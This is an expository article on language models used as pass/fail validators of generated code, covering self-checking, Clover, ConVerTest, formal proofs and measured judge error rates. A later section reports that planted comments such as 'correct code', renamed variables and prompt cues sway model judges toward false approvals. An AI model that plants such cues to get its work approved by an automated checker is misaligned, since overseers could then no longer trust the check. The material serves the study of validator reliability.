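# Language models as consistency validators for code: pass/fail verdicts, corrected artifacts and the reliability of self-checking

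## What an LLM validator is and why pipelines use one

An LLM validator is a step in a software pipeline where a large language model (LLM) checks the output of an earlier step and determines whether it can continue. That output is usually code and related material, such as tests, configuration files and descriptions of what a function does. The model returns a pass or a fail, usually with a reason, and in many pipelines it also returns a corrected version of anything that fails. Developers use validators where models generate code in bulk and no person reads every file.

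A typical pipeline works like this:

1. A model receives a request and writes several artifacts. An artifact is anything the pipeline produces and passes on. Artifacts that must work together are components.
2. Ordinary programs throw out what is plainly broken, such as files that do not parse.
3. The validator receives the remaining artifacts, along with instructions on what to check, and returns its verdict.
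4. The pipeline acts on the verdict. It accepts the artifacts, replaces them with the validator's own version, sends them back for regeneration, or discards them.

Pipelines differ most in the last step. *Discovery Agents for Real-Time Analytics* (Rossiello and Subramanian, 2026) describes a system at IBM that writes data-analysis programs. Its verification step sorts problems into errors, warnings and informational messages. An error stops the program from going further, a warning lets it run with a caveat, and a rejected program can go back to the generating model with the validator's feedback. In the pipeline of *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the validator compares each library call with the library's current documentation. When it finds a mismatch, it sends back the problem's category, exact location and description, along with instructions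 for the fix, and the generator rewrites only the affected part.

Regeneration needs a stopping rule, since a model can fail the same check indefinitely. The pipeline behind *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on tool-using AI agents, returns a recoverable failure to the generating model at most five times and then discards the task. (Its validator is ordinary code, with no language model in it.)

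Replacement is the riskiest of the four options. Instructor's *Semantic Validation with LLMs*, a guide to a Python library for extracting structured data from language models, describes a setting that lets the validating model fix an invalid value itself. A regenerated artifact normally goes back through the validator, but a replacement may go straight into the product, checked only by the model that wrote it.

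### Why the validator is a model

Older ways of checking code need something that a generation pipeline usually lacks. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 studies that use language models to judge software artifacts, 27 of them on generated code, and describes the limits of the alternatives. Running code against tests works, but people must first write a comprehensive test suite and set up somewhere to run it. Scoring code by its similarity to a known good answer isn't possible when a pipeline generates new programs, because no such answer exists. Human review is the ideal, but in a survey cited in the paper, 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that it is problematic, mainly because it takes time, money and specialised knowledge. A language model can judge code without a reference answer or tests, though its judgment may not be reliable.

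The other reason is that many rules exist only in ordinary language, and nobody can compile a sentence like "the description must match what the function does". Instructor's *Good LLM Validation is Just Good Validation* gives a toy example from content moderation: a filter that blocks the words "rob" and "steal" accepts a sentence that recommends violence and silencing the witness, because it contains neither word. A model instructed "don't say objectionable things" rejects the sentence. One hand-picked sentence is little evidence of accuracy, but it shows the kind of rule that a word list cannot express.

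The evidence is better for code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines tools that developers offer to language models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting the two. A model choosing among these tools sees their names, input formats and descriptions but not their code, so a wrong description misleads it directly. Shi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, compare description with code across 19,200 tools. It flagged 1,907 of them (9.93%), and 775 of the 2,214 servers had at least one flagged tool.

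They also ran two conventional code scanners on 197 mismatches that human reviewers had confirmed. Semgrep flagged 5, Bandit flagged 34, and the checker built on the language model flagged 192. The comparison is biased toward the language model, because the scanners look for security faults rather than false descriptions, and because the researchers drew their sample from the checker's own verdicts, half of it from tools the checker had already flagged. Still, a scanner that matches patterns in code cannot compare that code with an English sentence, so I would expect a fairer sample to show a gap too, though perhaps a smaller one.

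### The refund example

A small invented case makes the vocabulary concrete. A pipeline is generating a customer-service environment, which is a simulated shop where an AI agent practises handling requests. For refunds, the generating model has written a function, a description for the agent to read, and a test:

```python
# 1. Function
def refund(order, amount):
    order['refunded_cents'] += amount        # amount is in cents

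# 2. Tool description
# refund(order, amount): Refund a customer. "amount" is a number of dollars.

# 3. Test
def test_refund():
    order = {'refunded_cents': 0}
    refund(order, 42)                        # a refund of $42
    assert order['refunded_cents'] == 4200
```

The function takes cents, but the description and the test assume dollars. An agent that wants to refund $42 reads the description and sends 42, so the customer gets 42 cents.

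This mistake is easy to make in real systems. The refund interface of Stripe, a large payments company, takes the amount as a whole number of cents (*Refund and cancel payments*), while plenty of other code uses dollars. Pan (2026), in *Your Tool Schema Validates Types, Not Units*, argues that models have seen both conventions many times in training and follow whichever one the context suggests. Sneha_Avuthu reported the reverse error in *MCP tool behavior issue*, a post on Shopify's developer forum: a catalogue tool returned a price of 600 with the currency USD, and the model told the user that a $6.00 T-shirt cost $600.

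A validator prompt for the refund components could read:

```
Below are a Python function, the description of it that an agent
reads, and a test. Decide whether all three agree on what the
function takes and what it does. Ignore style.
```

Return JSON with these fields:
  is_consistent: true or false
  reason: the disagreement, in one or two sentences
  revised_code: a corrected function, or null if all three agree
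```

The three components follow the instructions. A good response would be:

```json
{
  "is_consistent": false,
  "reason": "The function treats amount as cents. The description and the test treat it as dollars.",
  "revised_code": "def refund(order, amount):\n    order['refunded_cents'] += round(amount * 100)  # amount is in dollars"
}
```

Developers use the term "structured output" for a response with fixed, named fields like these. The three fields here closely follow the ones in Instructor's *Understanding Semantic Validation with Structured Outputs* (2025). The value of `is_consistent` is the verdict, and the function in `revised_code` is the corrected artifact. With that function, the test passes and the description is accurate. Changing the description and the test to cents would also have made the components agree, but the prompt specified only a new function.

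### Two ways to be wrong

A validator can err by passing components that disagree (a false approval) or by failing components that agree (a false rejection).

| | Validator passes them | Validator fails them |
|---|---|---|
| **Flawed:** the function takes cents, the description and test assume dollars | False approval. A $42 refund pays out 42 cents. | Correct rejection |
| **Sound:** all three use cents | Correct approval | False rejection. The pipeline regenerates or replaces working code. |

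When the validator's corrected code replaces the original, a false rejection can do more damage than a false approval, not just waste a little computing. Suppose all three components use cents, but the validator wrongly fails them and returns the function above, which multiplies by 100. The agent correctly sends 4200 for a $42 refund, and the customer receives $4,200.

The false approval rate is the share of flawed artifacts that the validator passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound artifacts that it fails. If a validator checks 40 flawed sets of components and passes 10, its false approval rate is 25%. If it also checks 160 sound sets and fails 16, its false rejection rate is 10%. These names are clearer than "false positive" and "false negative" because researchers disagree on what counts as a positive. Shi and colleagues count a detected mismatch as a positive, so the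 8 false positives among their 400 hand-checked tools are false rejections, and the 5 false negatives are false approvals.

Self-checking means that the model that produced the artifact also validates it. It can do this in the same conversation or in a fresh context, a new conversation without the exchange that produced the artifact. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes a fresh-context method in which the reviewing session receives only the finished artifact and a standard review prompt. A fresh context removes the earlier conversation but doesn't change the model's training. Pan therefore expects a model grader to approve unit errors, since the habit that produced the wrong unit also makes it look right. Pan offers no measurements for this, and the refund example alone cannot show whether this is true.

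### Other ways to check the same code

A compiler or type checker applies fixed rules to the form of the code. In the refund example it would find nothing wrong, because 42 and 4200 are both numbers. Some languages let programmers attach units to numbers, and Pan points out that adding cents to dollars then becomes a compile error. But someone has to declare the units first, and the compiler still can't check an English description.

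Fixed checks have an advantage over language models when the rules can be written down. *AgenticDB* (2026), a system that tunes database settings, uses a validator with no language model. The validator checks each setting's type, unit and permitted range against stored metadata and returns a normalised configuration. *ToolLoop* (2026) uses the language model Qwen-Max as its validator. Qwen-Max agreed with human annotators on 94% of 100 samples, but it sometimes passed a fractional number where the tool required an integer, an error that a schema check always catches.

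A test suite runs the code. Here the test fails because the function records 42 and the test expects 4200, so a test runner would expose the disagreement without a model. It would not show whether the function or the test has the wrong unit, and it would not check the description. If the generating model had written both the function and the test in cents, the test would pass, but the agent would still read "dollars" in the description. Some pipelines therefore combine test runs with model checks. In *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one agent runs tests and also checks that tool interfaces match their specifications.

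A ranking judge compares two or more answers and picks the best, so given two refund functions that both use the wrong unit, it still picks one. A validator decides whether a single candidate is good enough to use. He and colleagues call this point-wise evaluation, which can return an explanation and suggestions for improvement along with the result. A corrected artifact goes further than a suggestion because the pipeline can use it immediately.

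Only a human reviewer can ask whoever ordered the environment which unit they meant, but people can review only a limited number of items. Shi and colleagues checked 400 of 19,200 tools by hand. In *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an LLM auditor first checks that the parts of each generated task fit together, and human reviewers then filter what remains, leaving 227 tasks.

Anyone who adds an LLM validator to a pipeline therefore needs to know what it judges, whether its verdict is reliable, and whether the corrected function is better than the one it replaces. What it judges matters because components can be consistent with each other and still wrong, as when three refund components all use dollars but the shop wanted cents. Reliability is especially a concern when the model that wrote the function also checks it.

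## What it means for code components to agree

Components are consistent if they agree with each other, but a component is correct only if it matches what somebody wanted. A validator that sees only the refund function, its description and its test can judge whether they are consistent. Whether they are correct depends on what the shop wanted, which isn't in the prompt.

Each component can be treated as a limit on behaviour, where a behaviour specifies what a program does on every possible input. A function permits exactly one behaviour, its own. A description permits every behaviour that fits its words, and a test permits every behaviour that gives the expected result on the inputs it tries. B(c) denotes the set of behaviours that component c permits, and W denotes the set the user would accept.

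- Components are compatible if at least one behaviour belongs to every B(c). If one of the components is a function, this means that the function breaks none of the rules in the others.
- Components are equivalent if every B(c) is the same set, so that each carries the same information about behaviour.
- A component is correct if B(c) lies inside W, so that the user would accept anything it permits.

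The refund prompt didn't specify whether components that "agree" must be compatible or equivalent. A test can normally only be compatible with a function, because it tries a few inputs and doesn't determine what the function should return for the rest.

If a function is compatible with a description, and the description is correct, then the function is correct too. So a consistency check can show that one component is correct only if there is already a reason to trust at least one other component in the set.

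### Three hard cases

When all three refund components use dollars but the shop wanted cents, comparing them won't reveal the mistake. Adding the shop's original request to the prompt would help, but only if the request includes the unit. Often it doesn't, because the writer thought the unit was obvious. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as a conflict between the software and the implicit rules for how it should work, which covers this situation.

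A specification can also be so weak that almost any code satisfies it. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes preconditions (what must hold before a function runs) and postconditions (what must hold afterwards), and the verifier tries to prove that the code always meets them. In the example, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the postcondition only requires a result of zero or more. A function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes, so it is compatible with the specification but far from equivalent to it.

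This happens outside toy examples. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced another team's pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had proved that those programs terminate and are well formed, but nothing general about what they compute, so the acceptance rate was close to useless as a measure of correctness. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the accompanying specification. This figure only counts references, so it misses good postconditions written out in place and includes meaningless ones that refer to a named definition. The pipeline's prompt also used an example without a postcondition, so the model was following its instructions when it left them out.

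The remaining hard case is a contradiction with nothing to settle it. MBPP-DFY-50 is a set of 50 Dafny programs that researchers translated by hand from Python. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) reprints one of them, a method that checks an array for consecutive numbers. The method's description allows empty arrays, but its precondition forbids them. One of the two has to change, but nothing in either indicates which.

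In such a case, a fail verdict is well defined but a corrected artifact isn't. A majority vote among three components can mislead when they aren't independent. In the refund example, the description and the test both use dollars and the function doesn't, but if the generating model wrote the test from the description, the test adds no independent evidence for dollars. A pipeline needs a rule about which component takes precedence, or a person to ask. The refund prompt implied such a rule by asking only for a revised function.

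### How Clover checks three components against each other

Sun and colleagues built Clover, a checker that uses the strict reading of consistency, in which components must be equivalent. It takes a function's code, its docstring (a plain-language description) and its formal annotations (preconditions and postconditions). Each of the three must determine a single result for every input. Clover checks every pair in both directions, and the components pass only if all six checks succeed.

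Five of the checks work by reconstruction. Clover hides one component, has GPT-4 write it again from another, and compares the new version with the original. For example, if the annotations contain everything that matters about the code, GPT-4 should be able to write code with the same behaviour from the annotations alone.

Sun and colleagues' running example is `maxArray`, which returns the largest element of an array. Its precondition requires the array to have at least one element. One postcondition requires the result to be at least as large as every element, and another requires it to equal some element.

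| Direction | What happens with `maxArray` | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Code to annotations | Dafny tries to prove that the code always meets both postconditions. There is no reconstruction. | Prover |
| Docstring to annotations | GPT-4 writes new annotations from the docstring. Dafny tries to prove them equivalent to the originals. | Prover |
| Annotations to code | GPT-4 writes a new function from the annotations, with the name changed to `foo`. Both versions run on five arrays. | Sampled inputs |
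| Docstring to code | GPT-4 writes a new function from the docstring. Both versions run on the same five arrays. | Sampled inputs |
| Annotations to docstring | GPT-4 writes three new docstrings. Separate GPT-4 calls judge whether each describes the same behaviour as the original, and one "yes" is enough. | Model's yes or no |
| Code to docstring | As above, but GPT-4 works from the code. | Model's yes or no |

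When GPT-4 writes code or annotations that don't compile, it sees the error message and gets up to three tries.

Both directions matter because code can meet annotations that are too weak. If someone deletes the postcondition that the result must equal some element, the code still meets the remaining annotations, so Dafny's proof still goes through. But a function that returns a million for an array of small numbers would now meet them too. Checking from annotations back to code is supposed to expose this, because GPT-4 no longer has enough information to write the right function, though it may guess that the function should return the maximum.

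The three ways of checking agreement aren't equally reliable. If Dafny proves two sets of annotations equivalent, they are equivalent, but it sometimes fails to prove a true equivalence, which causes false rejections. Testing code on five arrays can miss a difference that would appear on a sixth. GPT-4's yes-or-no judgment is the weakest of the three. Sun and colleagues found that it detected contradictions between docstrings but often missed information that had been left out or added.

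### What Clover accepted and rejected

Sun and colleagues wrote 60 small programs of the kind found in introductory textbooks, each with a sound version and four faulty ones. To make the faulty versions, they:

- altered the docstring
- weakened the annotations
- weakened the annotations and the docstring together
- altered the code and annotations together, so that they no longer fitted the docstring

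All 240 faulty versions get past Dafny's own proof, so a pipeline that relied on the verifier alone would have approved every one.

With one attempt at each check, Clover accepted 45 of the 60 sound programs, a false rejection rate of 25%. With ten attempts, where one success was enough to pass a check, it accepted 52, and the rate fell to 13%. It accepted none of the 240 faulty versions in either setting, although its false approval rate could still be above zero in a larger sample.

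The total hides large differences between individual checks. With ten attempts per check on the 60 programs with weakened annotations, the docstring-to-annotations check, judged by Dafny, rejected all 60. The annotations-to-code check, which Sun and colleagues designed to catch annotations that are too weak, rejected only 16. The annotations-to-docstring check, judged by GPT-4, rejected 13. Without Dafny, many of these programs would have had a good chance of passing.

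The perfect score may also be partly luck. When the annotations and the docstring were weakened together, they still agreed, so the check from docstring to annotations should have passed. It rejected 30 of the 60, presumably because GPT-4 failed to reconstruct the annotations or Dafny failed to prove a match. These mistaken rejections still counted toward the correct overall verdict. A better model would make fewer such mistakes, so it would accept more correct programs but might also accept a few faulty ones.

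Clover also did well on programs that Sun and colleagues hadn't written. Of the 50 programs in MBPP-DFY-50, 17 were out of scope, 15 because they needed helper functions or predicates and 2 because their docstrings were too vague. Clover accepted 24 of the other 33 and rejected 9. Sun and colleagues examined the 9 by hand and found that 6 were faulty. They judged all 24 accepted programs sound. Clover therefore wrongly rejected 3 of the 27 sound programs (11%) and accepted none of the 6 faulty ones.

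Five of the six faulty programs had contradictions like the one about empty arrays. The sixth was supposed to report whether one list occurs inside another, but its last line always sets the result to false, regardless of what the loop before it found. The annotations permit this because the postcondition is true whatever the function returns. People had written this program and published it in a dataset of verified code.

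These results are for single, textbook-level functions and a model from 2023. Many of the false rejections happened because GPT-4 got Dafny's syntax wrong, so a current model would probably accept more sound programs. The choice of model matters, since Clover accepted 2 of the 60 with CodeLlama-34b, an open model of the same period. But a better model alone doesn't extend Clover to a real refund function, which calls other functions and changes stored data.

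### Why agreement is evidence of correctness

Sun and colleagues describe Clover as reducing the problem of checking correctness to the easier problem of checking consistency. Something has to justify that step, given that components can agree and be wrong. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Two components come from the same request, and an error in one doesn't make the same error in the other more likely.
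2. There are many ways to get a request wrong and few ways to get it right, so two separate errors seldom match.
3. The comparison notices when the components differ.
4. Therefore, components that match are probably both right.

Agreement between two components is better evidence that both are right when their errors are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each component is right 80% of the time, and that two wrong components with unrelated errors match one time in ten. If errors are independent, both components are right in 64% of cases and wrong in the same way in 0.4%, so 99.4% of matching pairs are right. If instead, whenever one component is wrong, the other repeats the error half the time, only about 88% of matching pairs are right. If the other component always repeats the error, every pair matches and 80% are right, which is no better than skipping the comparison.

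The refund example also casts doubt on the idea that errors seldom match. There are only two plausible units, so two components that are both wrong about the unit must be wrong in the same way. Even if the components err fully independently, the figure drops from 99.4% to 94%.

Sun and colleagues give a more formal version of this for a single reconstruction check. Their upper bound on the probability of accepting an inconsistent pair is

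c₀ + (1 − c₀)(1 − p) + (1 − c₀) · p · u

Here p is the probability that the model settles clearly on one reconstruction, and u is the probability that a stray reconstruction matches by chance. The important term is c₀, the probability that the model's most frequent reconstruction matches the faulty component. Repeating the check does not reduce c₀.

In the main experiment c₀ was presumably small, because Sun and colleagues had made the faults themselves by altering correct components. But in a generation pipeline, the model that reconstructs the code may also have written the original from the same description, and if it misread the description once, it may well misread it again. Sun and colleagues accept that Clover can't detect an edge case that the code, docstring and annotations all miss. They expected such cases to be rare and hadn't seen any in their experiments.

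The six checks are not independent, because programs that were easy for one tended to be easy for the others. With one attempt at each check, 75% of sound programs passed all six. If the checks were independent, their individual acceptance rates would multiply to 59%.

### How independent are components from one model?

When a model writes tests by reading the code, the tests are not independent of it at all. If the shop wanted cents but the function takes dollars, the model's test will also use dollars and pass. The test records what the code does, so it would have passed whatever unit the function used. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) call this a "circularity of error" in *Consistency Meets Verification*.

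Writing each component from the request, separately from the others, is better, but a model's attempts still resemble one another. In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied 200 problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site, using DeepSeek-V3 and three Qwen models. For each solution that failed at least one test, they recorded which tests it passed and failed, then measured how similar these records were. Most pairs of model-written solutions scored above 0.8, where 1 means identical records. Human-written solutions varied much more.

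The 0.8 is weaker evidence than it seems, because two solutions that each fail a different one of 20 tests also score exactly 0.8 on this measure. The contrast with people and the count of distinct failure patterns are better evidence. People produced more patterns than models did, and several models together produced more than any one alone. This is a reason to have different models write the code and the tests, although the two wouldn't be fully independent, since solutions from different models were also fairly similar.

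Zhang and colleagues also had the models write editorials, which explain how to solve a problem. Giving a model its own editorial before it wrote the code barely improved the code, while giving it an editorial by a person helped a lot. This suggests that a model's explanation and its code mostly come from the same understanding of the problem, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the understanding is right.

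Editorials usually scored up to 20 percentage points higher than code, so models sometimes explained a correct solution and then implemented it incorrectly. Comparing a description with code should be good at catching such errors and much worse at catching a misread request. DeepSeek-V3 was better at judging its own solutions on the hardest problems than on those of medium difficulty. But its solutions to hard problems are often wrong, so always predicting failure would also work well there.

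ConVerTest, the method that Taherkhani and colleagues propose, tries to get useful evidence out of agreement without any trusted code. A model writes outlines of tests from the task description and completes each outline several times, and the most common completion wins. Separately, the model writes several solutions from the same description, questioning and revising each one. Then every solution runs against every test, a step known as dual execution agreement. Solutions that pass exactly the same tests form a group, and each group gets a score:

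score = tests passed × √(solutions in the group)

ConVerTest takes a solution from the highest-scoring group as the reference and discards every test that this solution fails. For example, four solutions that pass the same 9 tests score 18, while a lone solution that passes 12 tests scores 12, so the reference would come from the group of four. This makes sense if agreement among solutions indicates correctness. If the four share a misreading and the lone solution is correct, ConVerTest picks the wrong reference and discards good tests.

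Taherkhani and colleagues tried the method with three models from 2025 on two sets of Python problems, BigCodeBench-Hard and LBPP. They used known correct solutions to check which tests were valid. The last column below is approximate because it is calculated from their rounded percentages.

| Model | Problems | Valid tests before filtering | Valid tests after | False rejection rate | False approval rate |
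|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | BigCodeBench-Hard | 72% | 86% | 5% | about 40% |
| GPT-5-Mini | LBPP | 77% | 84% | 4% | about 60% |
| Qwen3-Coder | BigCodeBench-Hard | 76% | 91% | 9% | about 30% |
| Qwen3-Coder | LBPP | 73% | 88% | 7% | about 35% |
| Gemma | BigCodeBench-Hard | 51% | 90% | 10% | about 10% |
| Gemma | LBPP | 53% | 84% | 11% | about 20% |

The filter clearly helps and discards few valid tests, but between 9% and 16% of the tests it keeps are invalid. With GPT-5-Mini on LBPP, it approved more than half of the invalid tests. Gemma wrote the worst tests but had the lowest false approval rates. One possible explanation, which six rows of results can't confirm, is that Gemma's errors are scattered and easy to outvote, while a stronger model's remaining test errors tend to appear in its code too.

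In a sample of 100 invalid tests, 28 required behaviour that the description never asked for, 15 were based on a misunderstanding of its logic, and 12 came from an ambiguous or incomplete description. The same model can easily go wrong in the same place when it writes code from the same description.

Shared errors don't always defeat the check. In another of Sun and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 wrote both code and annotations from the docstring, 20 times for each of the 60 textbook programs, and Clover then used GPT-4 again to check the results. GPT-4 got at least one attempt right for 41 programs. Clover accepted a right answer for 39 of them and never accepted a wrong one. Because the mistakes were GPT-4's own rather than planted, this experiment is better evidence about self-checking than the main one. However, it covers only very easy programs, whose docstrings GPT-4 had little trouble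 understanding.

### What a formal proof settles

A formal proof shows that code is consistent with its specification for every input the specification allows. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model produces nonsense while searching for a proof, because a small, separate program will reject anything invalid. The same model can therefore write both the code and the proof without weakening the result, and independence is a concern only for the specification.

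*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes work by Anthropic and its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and check for failures. Unlike the fuzz tests, the proofs cover every possible input.

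EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for 239 fuzz tests and any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs apply to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, running on a model of Linux. The specification is modest, but checking all of it with a prover exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

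But a program can exit normally without doing what the user wanted. A refund function that pays out 42 cents instead of $42 still exits normally. According to Anthropic's work on logic bugs, such faults rarely trigger the failures that automated tools can detect.

In the same project, Claude went much further and proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to RFC 1950, the format's published standard. People wrote that standard decades ago, so an error in it is unlikely to match an error in Claude's reasoning. Most generated components, such as the code that handles one shop's refunds, have no comparable standard to agree with.

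The usual alternative is to have a model write the specification too. Vempaty and colleagues' own pipeline does this, with one agent writing the specification, another the code and a third the proof, all using Claude Opus 4.7. Every program it delivers comes with a checked proof whose postconditions refer to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs on one set of Rust problems failed hidden tests, and 14.8% on another. Faulty tests or translation errors could explain some of these failures, but many most likely occurred because the code and specification agreed but were both wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude more generally that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model of the system and the assumptions.

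Some of those assumptions concern the tools. The Ethereum Foundation examined proofs about SP1, a system for showing cryptographically that a program ran correctly, and listed the assumptions behind the proofs. These included the correctness of the core of the proof checker Lean, the correctness of the translation of the official RISC-V specification, and the consistency of memory.

Such assumptions occasionally fail. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes two ways of evaluating the same expression in Lean that gave contradictory answers, which was enough to "prove" anything. Lean's developers fixed the problem within five days. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fuzzed a verified version of zlib and found a buffer overflow. The bug was in Lean's runtime, supporting code that the program needs to run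 but that the proof didn't cover.

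## How a model judges whether components agree

Few generated components come with a formal specification and a proof, so most validators depend on a model's judgment. A pipeline can obtain that judgment in three ways:

1. The model reads the artifacts in a single call and answers.
2. The model explores the surrounding repository with tools, opening whatever files it needs, before it answers.
3. The pipeline runs the code, and the model judges what happened.

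A model can judge the refund components just by reading them, because the function, description and test fit in one prompt and visibly disagree. If the function only called `ledger.add(order, amount)` and `ledger` were defined in another file, a model that read only the function would have to guess which unit the ledger takes. A model with tools could open that file, or run `refund(order, 42)` and check what the ledger recorded.

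### Reading the code in one call

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, gave eight models a function's description, its signature and a candidate implementation, and asked whether the implementation was correct. The problems came from CoderEval, a set of Java and Python tasks with tests. People wrote some of the 2,686 candidates, and the same eight models wrote the rest. When judging, the models saw neither the tests nor a reference solution. The test results served as the ground truth.

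Crupi and colleagues first checked the tests. They removed 26 Java problems and one Python problem because a function that did nothing, or only returned a fixed value such as null, passed every test. They also removed 59 problems whose reference solution failed the tests.

GPT-4-turbo was the best of the eight judges, but it made many mistakes:

| | False approval rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
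| Java | 50% | 28% |
| Python | 35% | 54% |

In Python, the model approved 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones, so its approval was very weak evidence that a function was correct. Asking for step-by-step reasoning hardly changed the results. Restricting the comparison to functions that use only the standard library also made little difference, so missing context can't have been the main problem.

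GPT-4-turbo dates from 2023, and current models are far better with code, so these rates shouldn't be expected from a validator built today. The causes of the errors are more useful. Crupi and colleagues manually analyzed 15 false approvals and 15 false rejections from each judge to find what had gone wrong. In 37% of the false approvals, the judge overlooked a bug, such as a missing null check that the description explicitly asked for. In 32%, it lacked information about other code that the function needed to use, and in 27% the description was ambiguous. A better model would overlook fewer bugs, but it still couldn't read code that isn't in the prompt or determine what an ambiguous description was supposed to mean.

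Hallucination was the most common cause of false rejections, at 33%. The judge flagged statements that weren't in the function, or marked something as missing when it was there. Another 19% came from misreading the code. Some judges also rejected correct functions for being slow, although they hadn't been asked to assess speed.

#### Small changes to approved code

Crupi and colleagues tested whether the correct approvals reflected any understanding. They took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had approved and made two variants of each. One had a bug, inserted by a program that makes small random edits. The other behaved exactly as before but had a superficial change, such as a `for` loop rewritten as a `while` loop or a renamed variable.

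Both models rejected at least 88% of the buggy variants, and GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of those in Python. That is much better than its performance on ordinary wrong code, where its false approval rate was 35%. However, GPT-4-turbo also rejected 36% of the harmless Python variants and 21% of the harmless Java ones, although it had already approved the same functions in a different form. Some of its success with the bugs may therefore have come from a tendency to reject any code that looked odd, but the gap between 97% and 36% is too wide for that to be the only reason.

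The experiment also gives a reason for caution when testing validators on seeded faults. A random edit to a working function tends to leave something visibly out of place, whereas code that a model generates from a wrong interpretation of the task is tidy but does the wrong thing. A validator can therefore do very well on seeded faults and poorly on misinterpreted tasks.

GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java solutions, well above its overall rejection rate of 28%. Crupi and colleagues suggest that this is because human code looks less natural to a model. The difference may instead reflect problem difficulty, since people had solved every problem in the set, including the hard ones, whereas the models' correct solutions probably came mostly from the easier problems.

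#### Comparing code with a description

The second half of the same study tests a task closer to a consistency validator's. Nine people and five models scored 1,163 short summaries of functions from 1 to 5, partly on whether each summary covered what the code does. On this question, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median human score was 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The human judges' agreement with one another was 0.81 and 0.69. GPT-4-turbo did much better at comparing code with a summary than at deciding whether code was correct, where its agreement with the tests was 0.21 and 0.10. However, the two measures aren't quite the same, and a summary can lose points for being incomplete without being false.

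### Comments and names that change the verdict

A model that judges code also reads parts that don't affect the program's behaviour, such as comments. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 200 programming-contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution per problem. They removed all comments, asked models to judge the solutions, and then repeated the test after making changes that don't affect a program's behaviour. The table shows the Python results for three of these changes. Each cell gives the false approval rate, then the false rejection rate.

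| Judge | No change | Comment added: "correct code" | Variables renamed to random letters | Comments added that describe a different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% / 15% | 49% / 8% | 45% / 13% | 18% / 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% / 20% | 48% / 12% | 48% / 16% | 24% / 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% / 36% | 35% / 17% | 31% / 27% | 15% / 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% / 51% | 42% / 17% | 18% / 50% | 7% / 76% |

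The two-word comment made every judge more lenient toward both correct and incorrect code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's false approval rate nearly doubled, but its overall accuracy still rose from 72% to 74% because it had been rejecting so much correct code. The increase in false approvals would therefore be missed if only accuracy were measured. A comment in which the author claims to be a beginner made the judges stricter.

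Random variable names also mostly made the judges more lenient, even though they should make code harder to follow. Moon and colleagues tested this further with Gemini 2.0 Flash and found that the effect began with two-character names and grew as the names got longer. Padding each program with eight unused functions also raised the false approval rate, from 37% to 53%.

This matters for generated code because the generating model usually writes comments too, and words them as confidently for a flawed function as for a correct one. A pipeline that only compares a function with its test could strip the comments first, but one that also checks the comments has to keep them.

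The last column should be read differently for a consistency validator. Moon and colleagues asked whether the code solved the problem, so they counted it as an error when a judge failed working code because of a false comment. But a comment that describes a different task disagrees with the code. If the judge's task had been to check whether all the components agree, as in the refund prompt, failing that program would have been right. What counts as a mistake depends on the question in the prompt, and a vague prompt doesn't settle which question the model's verdict answers.

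Having the model write test cases before it gave a verdict helped only a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash became less sensitive to the misleading comments, but the "correct code" comment still raised its false approval rate, from 30% to 37%. Its false rejection rate on unchanged code went up from 20% to 36%.

The wording of the prompt can have similar effects. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) kept the code fixed and changed only the judge's instructions. Cues in the prompt raised accuracy when they favoured the right answer and lowered it, often severely, when they favoured the wrong one. A cue they call distraction reduced a GPT-based judge's accuracy on generated tests from 77% to 63%. Their judges chose between two candidates, so the effect on a pass/fail verdict could be larger or smaller. One of the harmful cues was a hint that a candidate had been refined, and a pipeline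 gives much the same hint whenever it tells the validator that a version has been corrected.

### Exploring the repository

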